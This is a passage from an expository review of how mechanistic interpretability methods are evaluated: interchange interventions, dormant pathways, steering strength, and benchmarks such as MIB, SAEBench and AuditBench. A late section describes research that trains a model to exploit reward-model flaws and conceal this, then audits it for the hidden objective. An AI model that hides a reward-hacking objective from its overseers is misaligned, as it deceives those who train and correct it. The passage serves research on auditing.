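In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that this geometry will be common but object to calling it an illusion. Activations vary along many directions, and there is no reason to expect the next matrix to use every part of the directions a model relies on, so even a faithful direction can have a part that the matrix ignores. They prefer to see these cases as discoveries about how representations are distributed.

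They also argue that the removal test rejects good directions. In the toy network, the part of the *h₃* direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so *h₃* would also count as an illusion. But the swap formula requires a direction of length one, and this one is shorter. After rescaling, the hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so *h₃* passes. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects the output. The example therefore shows that the test can miss a bad direction, but not that it rejects good ones.

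Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this toy network, because describing its hidden activations in rotated coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They argue that this objection doesn't apply to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

The disagreement about GPT-2 is partly about metrics. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got almost the same accuracies, about 70% in the main activation and 4% inside the MLP. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 solves the task more than 90% of the time. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference without any noticeable effect.

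On this task, though, the model typically assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. A fall of 46.7% would reduce that to roughly 6 times, a real change even if the answer stays the same. Since several components usually contribute to the same task, three changes of this size would reverse the answer. The low accuracy is a good reason not to call the direction the model's main representation of name position, but it doesn't justify dismissing the direction's effect. Neither group's results show how often a successful swap depends on a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

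### Harmless and harmful changes

An intervention can activate a dormant pathway only by putting the model in an off-distribution state, which interventions often do. Grant and colleagues examined difference-in-means vectors, SAE reconstructions and DAS in language models. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from ordinary activations more than ordinary activations differ from each other.

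As with ablation, an off-distribution state can be harmless. Even the correct swap creates one, since the toy network has no ordinary state in which *h₁* is 1 and *h₃* is 5, but the output doesn't depend on *h₁*. Setting *h₂* to 2, however, undermines a claim about the network's mechanism because the output then depends on a normally inactive number.

Grant and colleagues construct a similar case for steering. Their network sorts activations into two classes, A and B, and one of its hidden units computes

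*u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)*

This unit is zero for every ordinary activation in the example. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class B, gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so *u* becomes 0.5. This unit alone changes the network's answer to A. Adding the same vector to the other class B example, (0, 0, 1, 1), also changes the answer to A, but there *u* stays at zero and the change comes from a unit that the network normally uses for class A. A researcher who counts changed answers would record both cases as successes.

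One remedy is to train DAS with a penalty that keeps swapped activations close to ordinary activations with the same variable values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues warn that this only reduces the risk, because a small deviation can still activate a hidden pathway.

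### Pathways planted on purpose

To check whether a test can recognise harmful cases, researchers need to know which cases are harmful. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their study is a single preprint from September 2026, so its results are provisional.

In one task, the models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit responds to one direction *u* in a later layer's input *x*:

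*a = max(0, u · x − b)*

The threshold *b* is slightly above the highest value of *u · x* on any of the study's prompts. The units therefore do nothing until an intervention pushes *u · x* above *b*, and the model's ordinary answers stay the same. The researchers can also switch the units off. If an intervention gives the predicted answer only when the units are on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

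Some pathways consist of new units, and others push existing neurons outside their normal range. The pathways that are hardest to detect affect 128 existing neurons but keep each within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions and tested several ways of identifying those that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. An obvious way is to measure how far the altered activation lies from ordinary ones. For their own test, they recorded the range of each later-layer MLP neuron at the last token in ordinary runs with the same answer, then repeated the intervention with each neuron held within its range. If this lowers a preference from 4 to 1 and the typical preference is 2, the score is (4 − 1)/2, or 1.5. A harmless change that doesn't affect later layers scores zero.

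A more elaborate version first moves each layer's neuron values towards combinations that occur in similar ordinary runs. The table shows the range of results across models and tasks. Each number is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success produced by the wrong mechanism above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Unusual neuron values | Unusual combinations only |
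|---|---|---|
| Distance from ordinary activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding neurons within range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Restoring ordinary combinations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was often worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from successes through planted pathways. The latter tended to be closer to ordinary activations, probably because a small push is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the model's own variable takes a larger one. These figures are for distances to nearby activations. Distance from the overall mean, which *reward-lens* uses, did better in some settings and worse in others. A researcher therefore can't assume an intervention is safe just because the altered activation looks normal.

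The strong results for unusual neuron values are less impressive than they look, because holding neurons within range removes almost exactly what the researchers planted, and Liu and Chen call these cases a sanity check. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the simple version scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Restoring ordinary combinations helped on most tasks, but scores on the pronoun task stayed close to chance in Qwen and GPT-2.

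They also found that DAS tends to rely on hidden pathways when these are easier to use than the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on models whose hidden pathways produced unusual neuron values, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. For GPT-2 choosing between "is" and "are", where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7%, but it reached 76% in Qwen. Penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, and lowered the success rate slightly.

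### What the test finds in unmodified models

Planted pathways show that an intervention can go wrong, but not how often. Liu and Chen therefore applied the range test to the original models and counted the successful interventions that lost more than a typical preference. At most 0.8% of successful patches, swaps and added vectors met this criterion in any setting in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none did in Qwen.

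They then restricted DAS to less promising directions by excluding the one it had originally found and the main directions in which activations vary. With one such main direction excluded, DAS still had 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B, none of which met the criterion. In Qwen, on the choice between "is" and "are", about 30% of successes met it (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, 47 of 155 with four), but the restricted search succeeded in changing the answer in only about 6% of attempts.

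Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because nobody knows which mechanism produced the answers. Other components may also have compensated when the test limited the neurons, which would distort the estimate. The figures for the other models may be low because the same criterion misses some cases. On models with planted pathways, it detected between 80% and 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved unusual neuron values, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. It also can't detect a pathway that runs through attention heads.

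For these simple tasks, the results support Wu and colleagues' view that blatant cases are rare in ordinary experiments. They also support Makelov and colleagues' warning about searching for a direction that makes a test succeed. High interchange accuracy is much better evidence when the researcher chose the location for independent reasons than when a search succeeded only there.

### When any network fits any algorithm

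DAS normally uses a linear map between activations and variables. A more flexible map could find variables that are encoded nonlinearly, but it can also make success meaningless. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues think this raises doubts about what we can learn from nonlinear interventions.

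For example, suppose layer 20 encodes the monument but not its city. A flexible map could contain its own table of monuments and cities, and use it to convert the Colosseum activation into the pair "Rome" and "everything else about the Colosseum". The researcher then swaps "Rome" for "Paris". No ordinary activation corresponds to this new pair, so the map can convert it into something very close to the Eiffel Tower activation. The model answers "Paris", and the swap counts as a success, even though the city came from the map. A complex probe can mislead in the same way.

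Restricting the map makes the claim more informative. A linear map with one direction for the city can succeed across many monuments only if the network's activations for them are suitably arranged, so its success is evidence about the network. Testing on monuments absent from training also helps, because a memorised table has no entry for them. The researcher can also try the same kind of map on a network with random weights or with a deliberately wrong algorithm. If it does just as well there, the original success is only weak evidence about the network.

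Even a linear search can become trivial with too little data. In one experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to return the answer from the source prompt, which many directions could do, and that it probably wouldn't work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

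Under these restrictions, a linear search may miss the representation of cities if the network encodes them nonlinearly, and a search limited to one direction may miss a variable that needs three. A negative result therefore applies only to the kind of map tested. When a linear map gives a positive result, researchers still need to check for dormant pathways, because the misleading swap in the toy network was also linear.

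### How strongly to steer

When steering, the researcher chooses how strongly to add a direction *v* to the activation *h* by setting *α* in *h + αv*, whereas in a swap the source prompt determines how far the activation moves. If *α* is too small, a direction the model uses may seem to have no effect, and if it is too large, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the model's normal computation. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

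Suppose the value along a refusal direction is about 1 for harmless requests and 7 for dangerous ones, and never exceeds 8. Adding 6 gives a harmless request the value of a typical dangerous one. If the model then refuses it, the direction plausibly has the same effect on ordinary inputs. If refusals increase only after adding 20, the experiment has tested values the model never produces. Even a value within the normal range may conflict with the rest of the activation and put the model in an unusual state.

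An oversized swap can succeed through a planted pathway even when its direction was learned without one. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had learned on unmodified models and applied swaps of up to four times the normal size to models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways produced unusual neuron values, between 31% and 77% of the successes came mainly from the pathways.

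For this reason, reporting results for a range of strengths is better than reporting only the strength that works best. *reward-lens* does this by adding a vector at several strengths and plotting the change in the model's score. The controls used in removal tests are useful here too. In the following invented example, a researcher subtracts a refusal vector and then a random vector of the same length, and also measures how well the steered model does arithmetic.

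| Strength | Dangerous requests refused | Refused with random vector | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 4 | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| 8 | 25% | 84% | 85% |
| 16 | 2% | 30% | 20% |

The effect is largest at strength 16, but at that strength the random vector also removes most refusals and the model can barely do arithmetic. The result at strength 4 is better evidence that the direction is involved in refusal, because the random vector has almost no effect there and the model's arithmetic is intact.

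The right strength also depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants to control the model may not mind if steering uses an unusual pathway, as long as it works and has no unwanted effects. But unusual pathways can make those effects hard to find. Grant and colleagues extend their example by adding a third class, C, and a context signal that counts towards C. At a strength of 0.9, the signal is too weak to change the network's answer on ordinary inputs. After steering has activated the hidden unit, the same signal makes the network answer C. A test without that signal would show only the intended change from B to A, and nobody can test a language model in every context.

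## Have shared benchmarks and practical tasks produced a common standard?

The result of an intervention depends on the prompts, the replacement value and the strength, which each research group usually chooses for itself. Researchers have tried to make results comparable by publishing benchmarks with fixed tasks and scores, building networks whose mechanism they know in advance, and comparing how well methods perform practical tasks.

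### The same test for every circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one leaderboard for circuits and another for variables such as the country a city is in. The circuit tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. Researchers upload their circuits, and the organisers score them on private prompts.

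A circuit-finding method ranks edges, the connections between components, by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of edges, then the top 0.2%, and so on, and replaces everything outside the circuit. If *m* is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the counterfactual prompt, the score for a circuit with a share *k* of the edges is

*f(k) = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))*

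Here "nothing" means that every component has a replacement activation. A score of 1 means the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. Earlier papers had used such scores for two different purposes, so Mueller and colleagues report two numbers:

*CPR = ∫ f(k) dk*

*CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk*

CPR is high when a method finds components that help with the task. CMD is close to zero when circuits of every size behave like the whole model, so to score well on it, a method must also find the components that make the model worse. Suppose a method leaves out the harmful components, and its circuits favor the right answer twice as strongly as the whole model does. Its CPR would be about 2, an excellent score, but its CMD would be about 1, worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 that random rankings of edges scored.

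For the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, patching every edge separately gave a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02. One set of circuits can't produce both results, because a CPR averaging 2.30 would put the CMD, the average distance from 1, at 1.30 or more. The method must have used different circuits for the two scores, so there was no single best circuit even for one method, model and task.

Patching edges one at a time is too slow for large models, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients, a technique called edge attribution patching (EAP). The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, averages the gradient over several steps between the original input and the counterfactual one. Its lead over other good methods was small. Across eleven combinations of model and task, its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 and averaged 0.07, compared with an average of 0.08 for plain EAP. However, it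 had a higher CPR than plain EAP in every combination.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight ways of finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and got the best CPR, for example 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight combinations, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method depends on which score is used.

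Like other circuit scores, these measure which components a model uses, not whether a description of them is correct. They also share the weaknesses of patching. On GPT-2's names task, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it found the circuit using counterfactual replacements and 0.29 using mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the benchmark also uses counterfactual replacements to score circuits. Some of the advantage therefore comes from finding and testing a circuit with the same intervention. Standardizing the test intervention doesn't show that it was the right one.

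### Finding a variable

On the other leaderboard, researchers say where a model represents a variable, and the score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Some of the prompts come from RAVEL, a benchmark about cities that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. If someone swaps the country of Paris for that of Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say people there speak French. Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so an intervention with no effect should score about 50%.

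The table shows accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. For neurons and SAE features, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose which to swap. The last two rows come from the competition, where one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search (DAS).

| What was swapped | Continent (%) | Country (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
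| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DAS directions | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with a small added network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

DAS did best of the original methods, scoring 5 to 7 points higher than neurons. This is not surprising, since only DAS learned its directions from labelled examples of the variable. SAE features did worse than neurons, and for countries their average score was about the same as an intervention with no effect would get.

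The ranking of methods can reverse when they are compared at their best layers instead of by their average across layers. For the answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma-2 2B, DAS averaged 95% and swapping the whole activation averaged 61%, but at their best layers DAS scored 97% and the whole-activation swap scored 100%. Swapping the whole activation at a layer where the model has already computed the answer will transfer that answer, but it doesn't isolate the part of the activation that encodes it.

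The nonlinear versions gained 8 to 12 points over DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. The benchmark can't distinguish these two cases because both would produce the same score.

Low scores are ambiguous too. When researchers looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, DAS scored 54% in Llama, and the simpler nonlinear version scored 53%. In Gemma, every method scored at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest these models may have no variable for this step, or may encode it in a form the methods can't find.

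### Comparing SAEs with each other

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, scored more than 200 of them, of seven types, on eight metrics. These include loss recovery, automated interpretability, a version of RAVEL, and sparse probing, which tests whether a probe can recognise a concept from only a few SAE features. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs, whose features form nested dictionaries of increasing size, were best on five of the eight metrics. They were slightly worse at reconstructing activations, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them.

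Karvonen and colleagues designed two of the scores themselves. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), they train a probe to recognise professions from biased examples, such as a set in which profession and gender always go together. They then set the SAE features most closely associated with gender to zero and measure how much the probe improves at recognising professions. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they set the features for one class to zero and check that only the probe for that class gets worse. Both scores measure the effect of zero ablation on a probe, so they would stay the same even if the language model used none of the features involved.

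One of the benchmark's creators later tested six of its measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five results, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about

*Δ = 3.93 · s*

before the difference is reliable. For TPP with 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094 and *s* was 0.021, so *Δ* is about 0.083, almost as large as the score itself. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. With a single feature, its average was 0.763 and *Δ* was only 0.004.

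A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP both fell as SAEs trained, so they would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. With ten features removed, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs tested. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either score to evaluate SAEs. SCR and TPP account for two of the five wins of Matryoshka SAEs. The other three were on RAVEL, sparse probing and feature absorption, and Chanin did not audit feature absorption.

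The benchmark is also better at separating very different SAEs than similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several other scores, the best variant was different for each starting point. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for SAEs of different types and 0.08 for the four variants. Most papers on new SAEs propose small changes, so they depend on comparisons between similar SAEs, for which this benchmark is less reliable.

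### Networks with a built-in answer

None of these benchmarks can show that a circuit or feature is the right one, because nobody knows what the right one is. Lindner and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know which component carries out each step, so they can check whether a method finds it. But compiled weights look very little like trained ones, so for InterpBench (2024), Gupta and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent while forcing them to follow a circuit chosen beforehand.

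Mueller and colleagues trained a network of this kind for the task about Mary and John. Since they knew its circuit, they could calculate the probability that a method ranks an edge inside the circuit above one outside it. The table compares these probabilities with CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small, where the circuit is unknown. Better methods have a higher probability and a lower CMD.

| Method | CMD in GPT-2 | Known circuit found |
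|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual replacement | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Patching every edge, the best method in GPT-2, did worse than a random ranking at finding the known circuit. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall on the benchmark, only tied with information flow routes, a method that makes no interventions and looks for components with similar inputs and outputs. Mean replacements, which did badly in GPT-2, did slightly better than counterfactual ones.

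Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons why exact patching failed. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. The two columns also measure different things, since a set of edges can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the set the designers intended. The results cover only one network and one task. A random ranking should score about 0.5 and here it scored 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little, though the gap between 0.28 and 0.81 is harder to dismiss.

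Chanin checked the SAE scores against a simpler answer key, a data set of artificial activations made without a language model. Each activation is a weighted sum of a few of 16,384 known directions, plus a constant. Some features can be active only when a more general one is, as "pig" implies "mammal". Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and compared their features with the known directions. SCR scores computed by removing many features tended to be *lower* for the SAEs that had recovered the directions better. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability scores or RAVEL this way, because the artificial features don't correspond to anything that can be put into words.

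This applies to ordinary models only to the extent that they resemble the artificial ones. The artificial activations are sums of sparse linear features by design, which is the structure SAEs are built to find. Real activations may contain other kinds of structure. A score that ranks SAEs wrongly even under these favourable conditions is hard to defend, but one that ranks them correctly could still fail on a language model.

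Similar doubts apply to networks with a built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues describe the tasks in InterpBench as relatively simple, because people designed the circuits by hand. A naturally trained model also has to use the same components for thousands of other tasks, and it may have several backup routes for each. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the same planted behaviour is harder to interpret after some kinds of training than after others, so a success rate measured on one set of planted behaviours doesn't necessarily apply to behaviours that nobody planted.

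### Competing with a good prompt

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a practical task without already knowing the model's true mechanism. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by what it lets people do. They call work actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision serves a goal outside interpretability research, such as correcting a model's errors. They rate the work by how precisely it specifies the action and how much evidence there is that the action works. This criterion is evidently hard to meet, since even at a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

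Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. A developer who wants a model to refuse more dangerous requests can write a better prompt or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on examples). Steering with SAE features is useful to that developer only if it works better or costs less than these simpler options.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares methods for steering language models towards a given concept and for detecting concepts in text. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the simple difference-in-means method was among the best. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive at either task, and Mueller and colleagues consider their results for SAE features consistent with this.

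The rankings still differ in which methods they include. SAEBench can show that a Matryoshka SAE is the best choice among SAEs, but its leaderboard doesn't include prompts or probes. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do better than SAEs on several of its tasks, so a reader can't decide whether to use an SAE from the leaderboard alone.

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations did very well, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features generalised worse. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. The 113 datasets in Chanin's most reliable measure come from a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which also cast doubt on whether SAEs improve on supervised baselines.

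These comparisons favour supervised methods because the researcher already knew what to look for and had labelled examples. A probe for harmful intent can't reveal a problem that nobody thought of. SAEs might still be valuable for finding such problems, but testing that requires a different task.

A practical test of explanations meant for people would normally be a user study, but running one for every method is expensive. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose a cheaper first step, which is to train a machine-learning model to do the user's task with the same information a participant would have. In one of their three tasks, the user has to say whether a classifier's training data contained a systematic error, such as missing values filled in with the average. The researchers create many data sets with and without the error,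 train a classifier on each, and give the explanations to the simulated user.

If the simulated user can't learn the task from one kind of explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. When Chen and colleagues found a large difference between two explanations in the simulation, they found a similar difference among people. They recommend the simulation only for deciding which explanations to include in a user study. A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help people, because a trained model can use patterns in a list of numbers that a person would never notice.

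### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether interpretability could help people find a problem they didn't know about. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

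This exercise is a practical task with a known answer, since the organisers knew what they had planted. It is closer to a safety team's work than a deletion curve or a loss recovery score is. But it provides little evidence about any particular method. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing its objective. Unlike the fourth team, they had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the difference. With only four teams, one lucky guess could also have changed the outcome considerably.

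With AI agents as auditors, researchers can repeat such an exercise many times. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents, which found the objective in a minority of single attempts, and more often when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. AuditBench, published in 2026, extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare the tools by how often the agent succeeds.

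Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only needed the model's answers, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone did not make the agent more successful. This is a problem for benchmarks that score tools in isolation, although a human auditor might have made better use of the evidence. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so an auditing score depends on the planted flaw as well as the tool.

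### Useful and true

One objection to judging methods by their use is that a false explanation can be useful, so success on a practical task doesn't justify a claim about the model's mechanism. A steering vector may reduce refusals through a pathway the model normally never uses. In the study of fake hotel reviews, the explanation that helped participants most described a simple linear model rather than the classifier they were trying to fool.

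Orgad and colleagues reply that a practical test sets a higher standard, because it provides evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour instead of an artifact of the analysis. The strength of this reply depends on what the finding is compared with. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" works as a safety monitor. If random features work just as well, its success is no evidence for the label. If the feature detects more harmful requests than a trained probe and a well-written prompt, it must carry information that the others missed, so the explanation isn't empty. The label could still be wrong, since the feature could be responding to a style of writing that happens to be common in harmful requests.

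Besides usefulness, they want researchers to check whether a finding holds for other models and random seeds, whether intervening on the identified component has the predicted effect, and whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. A monitor that depended on writing style would probably fail when the style changed. These checks make the reply much stronger, but they are the same intervention tests whose results are so hard to interpret. Judging by use therefore adds a demanding test, but researchers still need the old ones.

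A practical failure also doesn't show that an explanation is false. Someone could describe a model's arithmetic circuit perfectly and still find that a prompt asking the model to check its work corrects more errors than a fix based on that description. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven work by arguing that nobody knows yet which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues partly accept this. They want the field to track practical results, but they don't require every paper to have them.

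### Five scores instead of one

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report five aspects of a method together. (Barez is also an author of the paper on actionability.)

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of a behaviour the explanation accounts for | Loss recovery |
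| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Agreement across random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Drop in the behaviour after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Share of errors fixed with and without it |

In this procedure, researchers first choose a model and a behaviour and define success in advance. They then pick baselines, such as random directions, single neurons and supervised probes. They apply the method several times with different seeds and settings, score it on all five dimensions, and publish everything, including the cases where the method failed. This would prevent several of the problems described so far. Testing SAE features against neurons from the start would have produced Mueller and colleagues' result years earlier, and running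 a second seed would have exposed many of the unstable SAE rankings that Chanin found.

Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and list its limits themselves. One is that thresholds are arbitrary. For completeness, they suggest counting the share of prompts on which ablating a component has a meaningful effect:

*coverage = share of prompts with |effect| ≥ τ*

Suppose ablating a feature lowers the probability of refusal by 2, 6, 11, 15 and 30 percentage points on five dangerous requests. Coverage is 80% if the threshold *τ* is 5 points, 60% if it is 10, and 20% if it is 20. No theory determines which threshold is right. Stability scores also depend on what researchers choose to test. One suggested score is the difference between the best and worst results divided by the average. If reasonable settings give results of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Testing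 only the two better settings would give 0.1/0.65, or 0.15, so researchers can make a method look more stable by trying fewer settings.

Another limit is the computing power and recruitment that evaluations require. Testing three seeds at each of three settings means training nine SAEs, and a user study also needs participants. The circuit leaderboard has many gaps even though it needs no participants. The team that averaged four methods submitted results for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task. Arad and colleagues can't tell whether such gaps were due to the methods themselves or to the computing power available before the deadline.

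Results also depend on the task. Barez and colleagues expect that a method could do well on factual recall and badly on reasoning. Something similar happened in the competition, where one method scored 0.01 on names and 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in the same model. Reporting more dimensions doesn't solve this, because scores on all five could change with the task.

The definitions create two further difficulties. First, attribution faithfulness checks importance scores against the measured effect of an intervention, which it treats as the truth. But zero, mean and resample ablation can give very different effects for the same feature, so a method's faithfulness would depend on which one the researcher used. Second, the framework has no separate score for whether a description is correct. For SAE features, it recommends checking whether people and language models describe a feature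 in the same way, but they may agree even when the examples have misled them all.

The protocol also lets each kind of method use its own measures within a dimension. For completeness, an SAE developer would mainly report loss recovery, while someone who had found a circuit would report how much of a behaviour it covers. Both numbers would appear under the same heading, but a reader couldn't use them to decide which method explained the model better.
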